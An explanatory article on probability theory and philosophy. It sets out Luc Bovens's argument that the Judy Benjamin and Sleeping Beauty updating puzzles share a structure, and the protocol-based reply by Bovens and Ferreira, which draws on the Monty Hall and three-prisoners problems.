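# "Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty": Luc Bovens's comparison of two updating puzzles and the reply to it

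## What are the Judy Benjamin and Sleeping Beauty problems?

In *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty* (2010), the philosopher Luc Bovens argued that two well-known puzzles about updating beliefs have the same structure and should therefore get the same answer, 1/3. This is surprising because the puzzles look so different and philosophers still disagree about the right answer to each one. The Judy Benjamin problem is about a lost soldier who hears a conditional probability over the radio, while the Sleeping Beauty problem is about a woman who wakes up not knowing what day it is.

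### Credence and conditioning

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with credence 1/2 in Heads thinks Heads is as likely as not. A person's priors are her credences before she receives some information, and her posteriors are her credences after she takes it into account.

The standard way to get from priors to posteriors is conditioning. Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, describes it as setting one's credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes to 0, then rescaling the rest so that they sum to 1 and keep their old ratios. Suppose someone has mislaid her keys, and gives credence 0.5 to their being in her coat, 0.3 to the kitchen and 0.2 to the car. She searches the car and finds nothing, so her credence in the car drops to 0. The remaining credences add up to 0.8, so she divides each by 0.8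 and gets 0.625 for the coat and 0.375 for the kitchen. The ratio of coat to kitchen is still 5 to 3, because not finding the keys in the car gives her no reason to favour the coat over the kitchen.

### Judy Benjamin

In *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, van Fraassen (1981) took the heroine of the Judy Benjamin problem from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy and her patrol are lost during a war game. The exercise area has a Blue half, belonging to her own side, and a Red half, belonging to the enemy. Each half is divided into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, making four cells. Nobody in the patrol can read the map, so Judy gives each cell a credence of 1/4 and Blue a credence of 1/2.

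She then reaches her own headquarters by radio. The duty officer doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but tells her that if she has, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters area. Then the radio gives out. What should Judy's credence in Blue be now? (In the 1981 text the officer gives an equivalent probability of 3/4; the "odds" wording is from van Fraassen's 1987 retelling.)

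Judy can't simply condition on the officer's message. Conditioning needs evidence that excludes some of the four cells, and after the message she might still be in any of them. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, make this point in terms of events. An event is a set of places where Judy might be, and "the probability of Headquarters given Red is 3/4" is not such a set.

The officer did give Judy a ratio. If she trusts him, her posteriors for Red Headquarters and Red Second Company must stand at 3 to 1. If her posterior for Blue is x, then her posterior is 3/4 of (1 − x) for Red Headquarters and 1/4 of (1 − x) for Red Second Company, and any x below 1 satisfies the officer's statement. Jeffrey's rule generalises conditioning to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of an object by candlelight that leaves the viewer 70% sure of its colour. But the rule requires new probabilities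 for a full set of alternatives, and the officer gave no new total for Red.

#### Van Fraassen's rule

The rule that van Fraassen examined fills the gap by selecting, from all the posteriors that satisfy the new constraint, the one that contains the least information relative to the prior. This information is the sum, over all cells, of the posterior times the logarithm of posterior over prior. It is 0 if nothing has changed and grows as the posterior moves away from the prior. The rule is meant to prevent jumping to conclusions the evidence doesn't warrant. A good part of its appeal is that it also agrees with conditioning and with Jeffrey's rule where those apply.

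For odds of k to 1 in favour of Headquarters, the posterior in Blue comes out as

2k^(k/(k+1)) / (2k^(k/(k+1)) + k + 1).

With k = 3, the term 3^(3/4) is about 2.280. Doubling it gives 4.559, so the probability that Judy is in friendly territory is 4.559 / (4.559 + 4), or about 0.533. Red Headquarters gets about 0.350 and Red Second Company about 0.117. Judy has therefore become slightly more confident that she is in friendly territory because of a remark about which part of enemy territory she would be in if she were there.

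The effect grows with the odds. Her credence in Blue is about 0.578 at 7 to 1 and about 0.654 at 99 to 1. The term k^(k/(k+1)) equals k divided by k^(1/(k+1)), and this divisor shrinks towards 1 as k grows. For very large k the formula is therefore close to 2k / (3k + 1), which tends to 2/3. Van Fraassen joked that Judy seemed to indulge in more wishful thinking the more dangerous her situation in Red would be.

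The mathematical reason is that Judy has to shift credence within Red to reach the 3 to 1 ratio, and this shift adds to the total information in proportion to how much credence Red still holds. Moving a little credence out of Red reduces the amount this shift adds. With natural logarithms, the total is 0.0654 if Blue stays at 1/2 and 0.0633 if it rises to 0.533. The rule is to minimise the total, so Blue rises even though the difference is small.

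#### The intuitive answer and the trouble with it

Most people think the probability of Blue should stay at 1/2. On this view, the two Blue cells stay at 1/4 each, while Red Headquarters rises to 3/8 and Red Second Company falls to 1/8. Grove and Halpern report that van Fraassen informally surveyed seminar and conference audiences and found that they overwhelmingly favoured this answer.

There is also an argument for it. Under van Fraassen's rule, the posterior in Blue is above 1/2 for every value of k except k = 1. Suppose, as Grove and Halpern do, that Judy knows in advance that the officer will quote her uneven odds, but not which odds. Whichever he quotes, she will become more confident in Blue, so it seems she should be more confident already. McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, treats this as a violation of reflection, the principle that a person's present credence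 should equal the average of the credences she expects to have after learning more. This looks like a serious problem for the rule, and it doesn't depend on an intuition about the number 1/2.

Someone who likes the general idea of changing one's beliefs as little as possible can also avoid this result. In *Learning From Conditionals*, Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) point out that the distance between two sets of credences can be measured in many ways, and they favour a measure that swaps the roles of prior and posterior in van Fraassen's sum. A short calculation shows that the minimum then falls at exactly 1/2 for any finite odds. *On Indeterminate Updating of Credences* (2022) defends the stronger view that messages like Judy's generally allow a family of rational posteriors rather than a single one.

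The intuitive answer faces a difficulty in the limiting case, where the officer's odds grow without bound and he in effect tells Judy that if she is in Red territory, she is certainly in the Headquarters area. Bovens uses this version. Here the officer seems to have excluded a cell, Red Second Company, and conditioning applies. Conditioning raises the three remaining cells from 1/4 to 1/3 each. Two of them are Blue, so Judy's credence is 2/3 in Blue and 1/3 in Red.

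Van Fraassen credits this observation to correspondence with Peter Williams, and came to think that it might supply the missing justification for the rule. The two procedures ought to agree wherever both apply, and they do, since 2/3 is the limit of the formula above. Someone who keeps her credence in Blue at 1/2 whatever the odds gets the limiting case wrong, according to conditioning. She could make an exception for that case, but then her credence has to jump from 1/2 to 2/3 when "almost certainly" becomes "certainly", which is not very attractive either.

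How much this objection proves depends on whether the officer's statement, in the limiting case, only excludes one cell. Eva and colleagues think it does. Giving Headquarters probability 1 conditional on Red means giving "Red and not Headquarters" probability 0, and they see no puzzle left. Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, disagree. They argue that Jeffrey's rule can handle Judy's message, and they would leave Blue at 1/2. In one of their examples, two sisters, Sarah and Marian, plan to have drinks at a hotel. Marian learns from the staff that a wedding party will occupy the indoor area if it rains, and she tells Sarah that if it rains tomorrow, they can't have their drinks at the hotel. This rules out "rain and drinks", but it would be odd for Sarah to think rain less likely as a result.

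Eva and colleagues reply that Sarah has learned both the conditional and that something would keep them out of the indoor area. If she conditions on both, and regards the obstacle as independent of the weather, her credence in rain doesn't change. That seems right, and it means that conditioning still works here. But it also means that a listener may learn more from hearing a conditional than its literal content. Van Fraassen's story leaves open what the duty officer knew and what else he might have said, and Bovens and Ferreira (2010) later based their reply to Bovens, *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty*, on that kind of missing information.

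### Sleeping Beauty

The other puzzle, Sleeping Beauty, became known to philosophers through Elga (2000), *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Robert Stalnaker had given it its name after seeing examples of this kind in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff.

Some researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days. During that time they wake her briefly, once if a fair coin lands Heads and twice if it lands Tails. After each waking they put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget the waking. Beauty knows all of this beforehand. When she first wakes up, what should her credence in Heads be?

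If the first waking happens on Monday and the second, if there is one, on Tuesday, then Beauty could be in any of three cells when she wakes: Heads and Monday, Tails and Monday, or Tails and Tuesday. (She sleeps through the fourth, Heads and Tuesday.) The two Tails cells belong to the same course of events and differ only in where Beauty is within it. Her uncertainty between them concerns self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when one is. Bostrom (2007) notes in *Sleeping beauty and self-location* that even if Beauty knew the coin had landed Tails, she couldn't tell whether it was Monday or Tuesday.

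#### Elga's argument for 1/3

Elga first supposes that Beauty learns the coin landed Tails. Monday and Tuesday would feel exactly alike to her, and the same facts about the world would hold on either day, so she should give them equal credence. Her credences in Tails-and-Monday and Tails-and-Tuesday must therefore already be equal before she learns how the coin landed.

Elga then compares the two Monday cells. The researchers need the result of the toss only after the Monday waking, so they could toss the coin on Monday night, and he holds that the timing should make no difference to Beauty's credence. If they toss it then and Beauty learns that it is Monday, her credence in Heads is her credence that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land Heads, which should be 1/2. If she reached that credence by conditioning on its being Monday, she must have given Heads and Monday the same credence as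 Tails and Monday beforehand.

So Beauty has equal credence in all three cells. Since these credences sum to 1, each is 1/3. Only one cell is a Heads cell, so her credence in Heads is 1/3.

A frequency argument supports the same answer. In 100 runs of the experiment, we would expect about 50 wakings after Heads and 100 after Tails, so about a third of all wakings would be Heads wakings. Elga mentions this argument but doesn't rely on it.

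A credence of 1/3 in Heads is puzzling because Beauty's credence was 1/2 on Sunday and she seems to have learned nothing since. She knew that she would wake up, and might even have known exactly what it would feel like. Elga accepts that she has learned nothing new. He explains the change by saying that what day it was had no bearing on the coin on Sunday, but does when she wakes. Her credence in Heads is then 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday. With credence 2/3 in Monday and 1/3 in Tuesday, the weighted average is 1/3.

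#### Lewis's argument for 1/2

David Lewis argued in a 2001 reply to Elga that Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2 on Sunday, and that only new evidence relevant to the coin could change it. She knew all along that the researchers would wake her, so waking up gives her no such evidence, and her credence in Heads remains 1/2. Lewis agrees with Elga that the two Tails cells should get equal credence, so each gets 1/4.

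If the researchers now tell Beauty that it is Monday, conditioning removes the possibility of Tails and Tuesday. The remaining credences, 1/2 for Heads and 1/4 for Tails and Monday, add up to 3/4, so after rescaling Heads has 2/3. Lewis accepted this, but many people find it hard to believe, since the coin may not have been tossed yet and Beauty knows that it is fair. Lewis's defence was that she has acquired evidence about the future, namely that she is not now in it. Bostrom finds this peculiar. If information about where one is in time can bear on a coin toss, then what Beauty learns on waking, that she is in the experiment and it is no longer Sunday, might bear on it too, and Lewis gave no reason for counting only the first.

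Bostrom objects to 1/3 as well. If the researchers wake Beauty on Monday and on a million days after that when the coin lands Tails, Elga's reasoning gives her a credence in Heads of 1/1,000,002. She would be almost certain of Tails even though the coin is fair and has not yet been tossed.

#### Two kinds of halfer

Thirders answer 1/3, and most published positions are thirder, according to Ackermans (2026) in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*. Halfers answer 1/2, but they disagree about what Beauty's credence in Heads should be after she learns that it is Monday. Lewisian halfers, like Lewis, say it should rise to 2/3. Double halfers, among whom Ackermans counts Bostrom and Meacham, say it should stay at 1/2.

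| | Heads and Monday | Tails and Monday | Tails and Tuesday | Heads, after learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The two kinds of halfer reject different parts of Elga's argument. Lewis denies that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/2 once she knows that it is Monday. Double halfers accept that it should be 1/2, but deny that she gets there by ordinary conditioning on the three cells. On their view, the 1/4 that was on Tails and Tuesday moves entirely to Tails and Monday, so the ratio of Heads and Monday to Tails and Monday falls from 2 to 1 to 1 to 1. Ordinary conditioning would have kept the original ratio, because it never changes the ratios between the cells that remain.

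Meacham offers a rule under which Beauty first divides her credence between the possible courses of events, Heads and Tails, and conditions only at that level. She then divides her credence in each course of events among the times at which she might be. Learning that it is Monday removes one of the times within Tails but not Tails itself, so her credences in Heads and Tails stay at 1/2 each.

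## How does Bovens argue that the two problems have the same structure?

Much of Bovens's four-page argument consists of choosing the right version of each puzzle. He begins with Judy and considers only the limiting case, which he labels JB′. In this case, her source is fully reliable and q, the chance of Headquarters given Red, equals 1.

### The limiting case

Setting q to 1 removes the difficulty in Judy's problem, which was that she couldn't condition on the officer's message. McNamara (2024) sets out van Fraassen's stronger claim about the original message, that if Judy's posteriors meet three conditions, she can't be following either ordinary conditioning or Jeffrey's rule. One condition is that the message should change only how her credence in Red divides between Headquarters and Second Company, and not, for example, how her credence in Blue divides.

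In JB′ Judy can update by conditioning, which gives each of the three remaining cells a probability of 1/3. The two Blue cells remain equally probable, as van Fraassen's condition requires.

But that condition also allows a different answer. Judy could move the whole 1/4 from Red and Second Company to Red and Headquarters, leaving 1/2 in Red and Headquarters and 1/4 in each Blue cell. Blue would still divide evenly. So the answer 1/3 depends both on excluding a cell and on conditioning's rule that the remaining cells keep their old ratios.

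### One grid for two puzzles

Bovens and Ferreira describe Bovens's conclusion using one four-cell grid for both puzzles. The eastern half is Red in Judy's case and Heads in Beauty's, and its posterior probability should be 1/3 in both. Since Red corresponds to Heads, Blue must correspond to Tails. The excluded cells must also match, which determines the other two pairs.

| Judy Benjamin | Sleeping Beauty |
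|---|---|
| Red | Heads |
| Blue | Tails |
| Headquarters | Monday |
| Second Company | Tuesday |
| Excluded cell: Red and Second Company | Excluded cell: Heads and Tuesday |

Judy's message, "if you are in Red, you are in the Headquarters area", corresponds to "if the coin lands Heads, today is Monday". If Beauty starts with a credence of 1/4 in each cell and conditions on this, she rules out Heads and Tuesday, and her credence in each of the other three cells rises to 1/3. Only one of them is a Heads cell, so her credence in Heads is 1/3, and her numbers match Judy's at every step.

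In the original story, however, Beauty never starts with a credence of 1/4 in each cell. On Sunday she knows that it is Sunday, so she gives no credence to its being Monday or Tuesday. When she wakes, she already knows that she sleeps through Tuesday if the coin lands Heads, so she never considers the Heads-and-Tuesday cell possible and then excludes it. She also can't get from her Sunday credences to her waking ones by conditioning, because conditioning only rescales credences and can't raise one from 0.

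### The modified Sleeping Beauty

Later writers credit Bovens with a modified version of the puzzle in which Beauty apparently learns the waking schedule only after she has woken. At first she knows that the coin is fair and that it is either Monday or Tuesday, but she doesn't know how her wakings depend on the coin. For all she knows, the researchers wake her on Tuesday after Heads. She can therefore treat all four cells as possible while she is awake, which the original puzzle doesn't allow. Then she learns the usual schedule and rules out Heads and Tuesday.

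For each result of the coin toss, the researchers might wake Sleeping Beauty on Monday only, on Tuesday only, or on both days. Before she learns the schedule, she has no reason to connect it with the coin. Her credence in Heads and Monday should therefore equal her credence in Tails and Monday, and likewise for Tuesday. If she also has no reason to favour either day, she should assign 1/4 to each of the four combinations.

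The schedule consists of two conditionals. One is that if the coin lands Heads, the researchers wake her on Monday only. This excludes Heads and Tuesday and leaves both Tails cells open. The other is that if the coin lands Tails, they wake her on both days. This rules out some schedules but doesn't empty any of the four cells, so on the coarse description that the analogy uses, Beauty has lost exactly one cell. (Critics have since argued that the modified puzzle leaves out too much about what she expected the schedule to be.)

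The change of timing matters because the case for 1/2 relies heavily on the claim that Beauty learns nothing relevant when she wakes. The case also depends on a principle that Hawley (2010), in *Inertia, Optimism and Beauty*, calls inertia, by which someone's credence should stay the same if her faculties stay in order and she neither gains nor loses relevant evidence. Hawley notes that few thirders reject this principle. Most of them look for relevant evidence that Beauty gains, but no account of that evidence has won wide acceptance. In the modified puzzle, the schedule is an obvious candidate, since Beauty learns it after she wakes.

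Frank Arntzenius and Cian Dorr, who are also thirders, had proposed a different way to give Beauty a fourth live possibility. In their variation, the researchers also wake Beauty on Tuesday if the coin lands Heads. A few moments after that waking, they give her an unusual experience from which she learns that it is Tuesday and that the coin landed Heads. Whenever she wakes, Beauty initially assigns 1/4 to each combination of day and coin result. If the experience doesn't come, she rules out Heads and Tuesday and assigns 1/3 to each of the other three. Arntzenius and Dorr hold that she is then in relevantly the same position as the original Beauty. Their Beauty does wake on Tuesday after Heads, whereas Bovens's Beauty only thinks that she might.

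Terence Horgan kept the story but changed the calculation. In *Synchronic bayesian updating* (2008), the waking Beauty first sets aside the fact that the researchers woke her today. From the rest of what she knows, including what she knew on Sunday and that today is Monday or Tuesday, she assigns a "preliminary probability" of 1/4 to Heads and Tuesday. She then conditions on the fact she set aside and gets 1/3 for Heads. Joel Pust objected that the preliminary probability is 0, because Beauty could never consider the matter if it were Tuesday and the coin had landed Heads. Horgan replied that this doesn't affect how well the limited information supports Heads and Tuesday.

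Hawley also objects to Horgan with a case in which a poster hangs on the door of Beauty's room. Beauty sees it on Sunday and knows that the researchers will take it down for the whole of Tuesday if the coin lands Heads. She can't see the door from inside, but she remains certain throughout the experiment that the poster is there. According to Hawley, this certainty, carried over from Sunday, already rules out the possibility that the coin landed Heads and it is Tuesday. The preliminary probability of that possibility is then 0 even on Horgan's own method, and learning that the researchers woke her doesn't change it.

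Neither objection works directly against the modified puzzle. Beauty is awake when she assigns 1/4 to Heads and Tuesday, and since nobody has told her the schedule, she knows nothing on Sunday that would rule it out. I think this is the main advantage of the modification.

The original Beauty, however, knows the schedule on Sunday, so the answer for one Beauty applies to the other only if the order in which they learn things makes no difference.

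### The argument in four premises

One way to set the argument out is as follows.

1. Before the information arrives, the four cells have equal credence, 1/4 each.
2. The information excludes exactly one cell: Red and Second Company for Judy, Heads and Tuesday for Beauty.
3. One should condition on what the information says.
4. Problems with the same structure deserve the same answer.

The numbers depend on the equal starting credences, which require more than a fair coin. Suppose Beauty's credence in Monday is m before she learns the schedule, and she treats the day and the coin as independent. Her credence is then m/2 in each Monday cell and (1 − m)/2 in each Tuesday cell. After she excludes Heads and Tuesday, her credence in Heads is m/(1 + m). This is 1/3 if m is 1/2, but about 0.41 if m is 0.7. It reaches 1/2 only if she is certain that it is Monday. (Hawley, a halfer, thinks the original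 Beauty should be certain of this whenever she wakes.) The same formula applies to Judy, with m as her credence in Headquarters. The even split is part of Judy's story, but many halfers deny that it has any bearing on the original Beauty.

Conditioning is possible because the information excludes a whole cell, which is why Bovens needs a fully reliable source. If Judy had some doubts about the officer and kept a credence of 0.1 in Red and Second Company, Jeffrey's rule would give the other three cells 0.3 each, and her credence in Red would be 0.4. The information must also do nothing beyond excluding that cell. Hawley doubts whether this holds in the variation by Arntzenius and Dorr. When the unusual experience fails to come, Beauty may learn not only that one cell is false but also that her situation is now like the one in the original puzzle.

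For both Judy and Beauty, conditioning on the content of the message then raises the probability of each of the three remaining cells from 1/4 to 1/3. Bovens and Ferreira later argued that this step is the error, because a person who receives a message also learns that she received this one out of several possible messages. *Updating Probabilities* calls updates that overlook this "naive conditioning".

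These three premises already give 1/3 for both JB′ and the modified Sleeping Beauty, with no need to compare them. The principle about shared structure lets someone who has an independent reason for her answer to one puzzle apply that answer to the other. It can also extend the result from the modified Sleeping Beauty to the original.

How plausible the principle is depends on what counts as structure. If it means only the starting credences and the excluded cell, the two problems match perfectly. But the grid doesn't show whether the cases it counts are separate. Imagine 400 soldiers, 100 in each of Judy's cells. Her message is true of 300 of them, and 100 of those, or 1/3, are in Red. Heads wakings make up the same proportion of all wakings in 100 runs of Beauty's experiment. However, the 200 Blue soldiers are 200 separate cases, whereas the 100 Tails wakings come from only 50 tosses. Someone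 who thinks Beauty should count tosses and not wakings will not accept that the puzzles are alike in the way that matters. The step from a modified story to the original can also be challenged, and Hawley mentions that Bradley rejects it for the variation by Arntzenius and Dorr.

### Which way the analogy runs

The analogy alone implies only that the two answers should match. A reader convinced that Judy should condition in JB′, and so have a credence of 1/3 in Red, therefore has a reason to become a thirder. Conversely, a reader who is already a thirder, perhaps because of Elga's argument, has a reason to accept that Judy's credence in Blue should rise to 2/3, even if that seemed odd at first.

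Someone who is sure that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/2 could also accept the analogy and conclude that Judy's credence in Red should stay at 1/2 instead of falling to 1/3. Judy would then have a credence of 1/2 in the Red and Headquarters cell and 1/4 in each Blue cell, the same credences that Lewis gives to the corresponding cells in Sleeping Beauty.

Bovens uses the analogy to support 1/3 for both puzzles. He introduces Judy first, and the calculation looks least controversial in her limiting case, which involves no memory loss or repeated wakings. The argument is therefore most persuasive when it goes from Judy to Beauty. A halfer who wants to keep the analogy has to explain why Judy shouldn't condition when her case has neither complication.

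## Why does the Monty Hall problem separate the two puzzles?

Later in 2010, Bovens and José Luis Ferreira published a reply in the same journal, writing that Bovens's argument "rests on a standard error in implementing Bayesian updating". The error is in the premise that one should condition on the content of the information.

The reply takes its correction to naive conditioning from a 1985 paper by the statistician Glenn Shafer. Naive conditioning uses only the content of a message, but Shafer argued that a person should condition on having received the message as well. How much difference this makes depends on the protocol, the rule that fixes how likely each possible message is in each possible state of the world. The Monty Hall problem is a well-known case where naive conditioning gives the wrong answer.

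### Monty Hall

A game show contestant chooses one of three doors, X, Y and Z. One hides a car and the others hide goats. She picks X. The host, Monty, knows where the car is and always opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat. He opens Y. Should she stay with X or switch to Z?

Naive conditioning rules out Y and gives X and Z a probability of 1/2 each, so she would gain nothing by switching. But if the car is behind Z, Monty had to open Y, and if it is behind X, he could have opened either Y or Z. Suppose he picks at random when he can open either.

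| Car behind | Prior | Probability that Monty opens Y | Prior times probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Y | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The products add up to 1/2, and dividing each by 1/2 gives the posteriors. So she should switch. In 300 games in which she picks X, Monty should open Y about 150 times, and the car would be behind X in only 50 of those. Many people get this wrong at first, including some well-trained mathematicians, but Fallis and Lewis write in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that there is little controversy about the correct answer.

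The answer would be different if Monty didn't know where the car was, tossed a coin to choose between Y and Z, and happened to reveal a goat behind Y. He would then have had a 1/2 chance of opening Y whether the car was behind X or Z, and each of those doors would have a posterior probability of 1/2. The contestant sees the same goat behind the same door in both versions, so she needs to know the protocol to work out the answer.

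### What else might the officer have said?

In the limiting case, the officer tells Judy that if she is in Red territory, she is in the Headquarters area. Suppose that he always tells the truth, and that his only other possible message was that if she is in Red, she is in the Second Company area. Only one of these messages is true when Judy is in Red, but neither is false when she is in Blue, so the officer can then send either one, just as Monty can open either door when the car is behind X.

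Let x be the probability that he sends the Headquarters message if she is in Blue. He needn't know that she is there. He may only have ruled out one of the Red cells, in which case x includes the chance that the cell he ruled out was Red and Second Company.

| Judy's cell | Prior | Probability of the Headquarters message | Prior times probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and Headquarters | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
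| Red and Second Company | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue and Headquarters | 1/4 | x | x/4 |
| Blue and Second Company | 1/4 | x | x/4 |

The products add up to (1 + 2x)/4. Dividing the 1/4 for Red and Headquarters by this total gives Judy's posterior in Red:

P(Red, given the Headquarters message) = 1/(1 + 2x).

If the officer has no preference between the two messages when Judy is in Blue, x is 1/2 and her credence in Red stays at 1/2. With 100 soldiers in each cell, he would send the Headquarters message to all 100 in the Red and Headquarters cell and to about 100 of the 200 in Blue, so about half of those who hear it are in Red.

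Bovens's answer of 1/3 requires x to be 1. That value would be right if the officer had set out to check only whether Judy was in Red and Second Company, and sent the Headquarters message whenever she wasn't. He would then send it to 300 of the 400 soldiers, including all 200 in Blue.

Judy may not know which of these protocols the officer follows. If she gives each a credence of 1/2, and doesn't think the choice of protocol depends on where she is, the probability of the Headquarters message is 3/4 if she is in Blue. Her credence in Red is then 1/(1 + 3/2), or 2/5. Other mixtures of the protocols give answers between 1/3 and 1/2. An answer above 1/2 would require the officer to favor the Second Company message when soldiers are in Blue, and nothing in the story suggests that he does.

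Naive conditioning also has a problem whatever the value of x. If Judy knows that she will hear one of these two messages and would condition naively on either, her credence in Red will fall to 1/3 whichever one she hears, so she could lower it before the officer speaks. Critics find the same fault in van Fraassen's minimum-information rule. Taking the protocol into account removes the problem. With x at 3/4, she has a 5/8 chance of hearing the Headquarters message, which lowers her credence in Red to 2/5, and a 3/8 chance of hearing the Second Company message, which raises it to 2/3. Her expected credence is therefore 1/2, the same as her prior.

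### Why Beauty's case is different

Beauty's evidence is that she is awake in the experiment. If she starts with 1/4 in each cell, as in Bovens's grid, she needs the probability of that evidence in each one. That probability is 0 in Heads and Tuesday, when the researchers never wake her, and 1 in the other three cells. The Tails cells correspond to Judy's Blue cells, so x is 1 and Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/3.

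Nobody in Sleeping Beauty's story has a choice like the officer's. For x to be 1/2, we would have to change the experiment so that, after Tails, the researchers wake her only once, on a day they pick at random. She would then have a 1/2 chance of being awake in each Tails cell, and the formula would give 1/2 for Heads. That is clearly right, since she would wake exactly once however the coin landed.

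The two puzzles share a grid and an excluded cell but can still have different answers. Beauty knows her protocol because the waking schedule fixes it, while Judy has to form an opinion about what the officer might have said. Halfers can accept this about Judy and still deny that Beauty may start with a probability of 1/4 in each cell and condition on being awake.

### When naive conditioning is correct

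According to *Updating Probabilities*, naive conditioning on a message is correct exactly when the message is equally likely in every state where it is true, ignoring states with a prior of 0. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, because the message gives a coarser description of the actual state, a set of states that includes it. The condition fails for the Monty who knows where the car is, since he opens Y with probability 1/2 if the car is behind X and 1 if it is behind Z. It holds for the ignorant Monty, who opens Y with probability 1/2 in both cases.

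A die example in *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) makes the same point without a host. Someone rolls a die and reveals that the result is either in {1, 2, 3, 4} or in {3, 4, 5, 6}, naming only one of the two sets. If the result is 3 or 4, both statements are true and she picks one at random. A listener who hears the first set should give 3 a probability of 1/6, although naive conditioning would give it 1/4. A roll of 1 or 2 always leads to that statement, while a roll of 3 or 4 leads to it only half the time.

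Judy's two messages overlap in the same way, because both are true throughout Blue. *Updating Probabilities* includes a proof that if there are only two possible messages and each has some chance of occurring, naive conditioning can't be correct for both unless the probability of their overlap is 0 or 1. Judy's prior probability of being in Blue is 1/2, so no value of x makes naive conditioning correct for both of her messages. Setting x to 1 makes it correct for the Headquarters message, but then the officer sends the Second Company message only to soldiers in Red's Second Company area. Anyone who hears that message should be certain of Red, whereas naive conditioning would give Red a probability of 1/3.

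The three-prisoners puzzle has the same form. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed, and the jailer agrees to tell a the name of one of the other two who will die. Naive conditioning lowers a's probability of execution from 2/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears. This is correct when he hears "b" only if the jailer always says "b" when both b and c will die. But then hearing "c" would mean that a is certain to die, since the jailer would have said "b" if a were to be spared.

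When the possible messages don't overlap, the condition holds whatever the probabilities. Beauty's waking evidence covers three cells and its absence covers the fourth, so her case meets the condition without any assumption about what the researchers prefer. So does Arntzenius and Dorr's variation, in which she either has the unusual experience or doesn't.

Overlapping messages can also pass the test if the actual state doesn't influence which question is asked. *Updating Probabilities* describes a procedure that randomly selects a way of dividing up the possibilities, independently of the actual state, and then reports which part the state is in. Suppose the officer picks one of the four cells at random, checks whether Judy is in it and reports the result. The message "you are not in Red and Second Company" then has a probability of 1/4 in each of the other three cells, so Judy should condition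 naively on it and give Red a probability of 1/3.

#### The modified Beauty

Bovens's modified Beauty is a harder case, because the schedules she might learn about overlap. With three options for each result of the toss (Monday, Tuesday or both days), there are nine schedules. Suppose she finds all nine equally likely. She would be awake in 24 combinations of schedule, coin result and day, six in each cell. If she treats these combinations as equally likely, the actual schedule has a probability of 1/6 in each of the three cells it allows. This meets the test, so she should give Heads a probability of 1/3.

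She could instead give each of the 18 pairs of a schedule and a coin result a probability of 1/18, divided equally between Monday and Tuesday if the researchers would wake her on both days. Each of the four cells still starts at 1/4. But the actual schedule now has a probability of 2/9 given Heads and Monday, and 1/9 given each Tails cell, so the test fails. Heads stays at 1/2 after she learns the schedule.

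Starting with 1/4 in each cell is therefore not enough to get 1/3, even in the version of the puzzle designed to make conditioning possible. Beauty also has to decide whether to spread her credence evenly over wakings or over coin results, which is close to what halfers and thirders already disagreed about.

### Other treatments of Judy's message

#### Grove and Halpern

Before Bovens wrote about Judy, Grove and Halpern had argued that her answer depends on what headquarters could have said. They proposed a protocol in which headquarters has its own credences in the four cells, and its message always reports one number, q, its probability that she is in the Headquarters area given that she is in Red. They suppose that Judy initially treats all possible sets of headquarters credences as equally likely. They also suppose that she trusts headquarters, so her own credence in each cell is the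 average of the credences she thinks headquarters might have.

This gives her a larger space of possibilities in which the message is an event, so she can condition on it. In this space, headquarters' credence in Blue is independent of q. Learning q therefore doesn't change her credence in Blue, which stays at 1/2 for every value of q, including 1.

The result for q = 1 seems to conflict with the simple argument that Judy has just excluded a cell. Grove and Halpern reply that the officer's number is rounded. They take "q is 1" to mean that q is within some tiny distance of 1, which differs from saying that the probability of Red and Second Company is tiny. If headquarters is nearly certain that Judy is in Blue, it gives Red and Second Company a tiny probability whatever it thinks about the rest of Red. A report that this probability is tiny is therefore evidence that headquarters favours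 Blue, while a report that q is almost 1 isn't. McCutcheon calculates both limits in Grove and Halpern's model and finds that the probability of Blue is 2/3 after the first report and 1/2 after the second.

McCutcheon mainly objects that the model is unrealistic. It makes headquarters' credence in Blue more than 390 times as likely to be between 0.267 and 0.268 as between 0 and 0.001, although headquarters might well have conclusive evidence that Judy is in Red. The model also assigns probability 0 to headquarters having ruled out any cell. This is a serious weakness in the limiting case, where a fully reliable source apparently has ruled one out. Grove and Halpern themselves point out that "equally likely" has no unique meaning for a continuous range of credences, so their starting point is one choice among several.

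#### Douven and Romeijn

Douven and Romeijn get 1/2 without describing a protocol. They list three things a solution should respect. Judy's credences within Red should match the officer's odds, her credences conditional on Blue or on either Red cell should stay as they were, and her credence in Red shouldn't change, because she has received no information that seems relevant to it. They then use a rule that Richard Bradley calls Adams conditioning, which changes the proportions within Red while holding the total for Red fixed. In the limiting case, it moves the entire 1/4 credence in Red and Second Company to Red and Headquarters.

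These are the credences that Judy gets from the formula when x is 1/2. With two possible messages, the Headquarters message has an overall probability of 1/2 if she is in Red and x if she is in Blue, so it is irrelevant to Red exactly when x is 1/2. Their third requirement is therefore an assumption about the protocol, though they present it as an intuition about the content of the message. They don't apply it in another of their examples, where Kate hears from a police inspector that if Henry robbed a jeweller, he also shot him. Kate strongly doubts that Henry could shoot anyone, so she becomes more confident that he isn't the robber.

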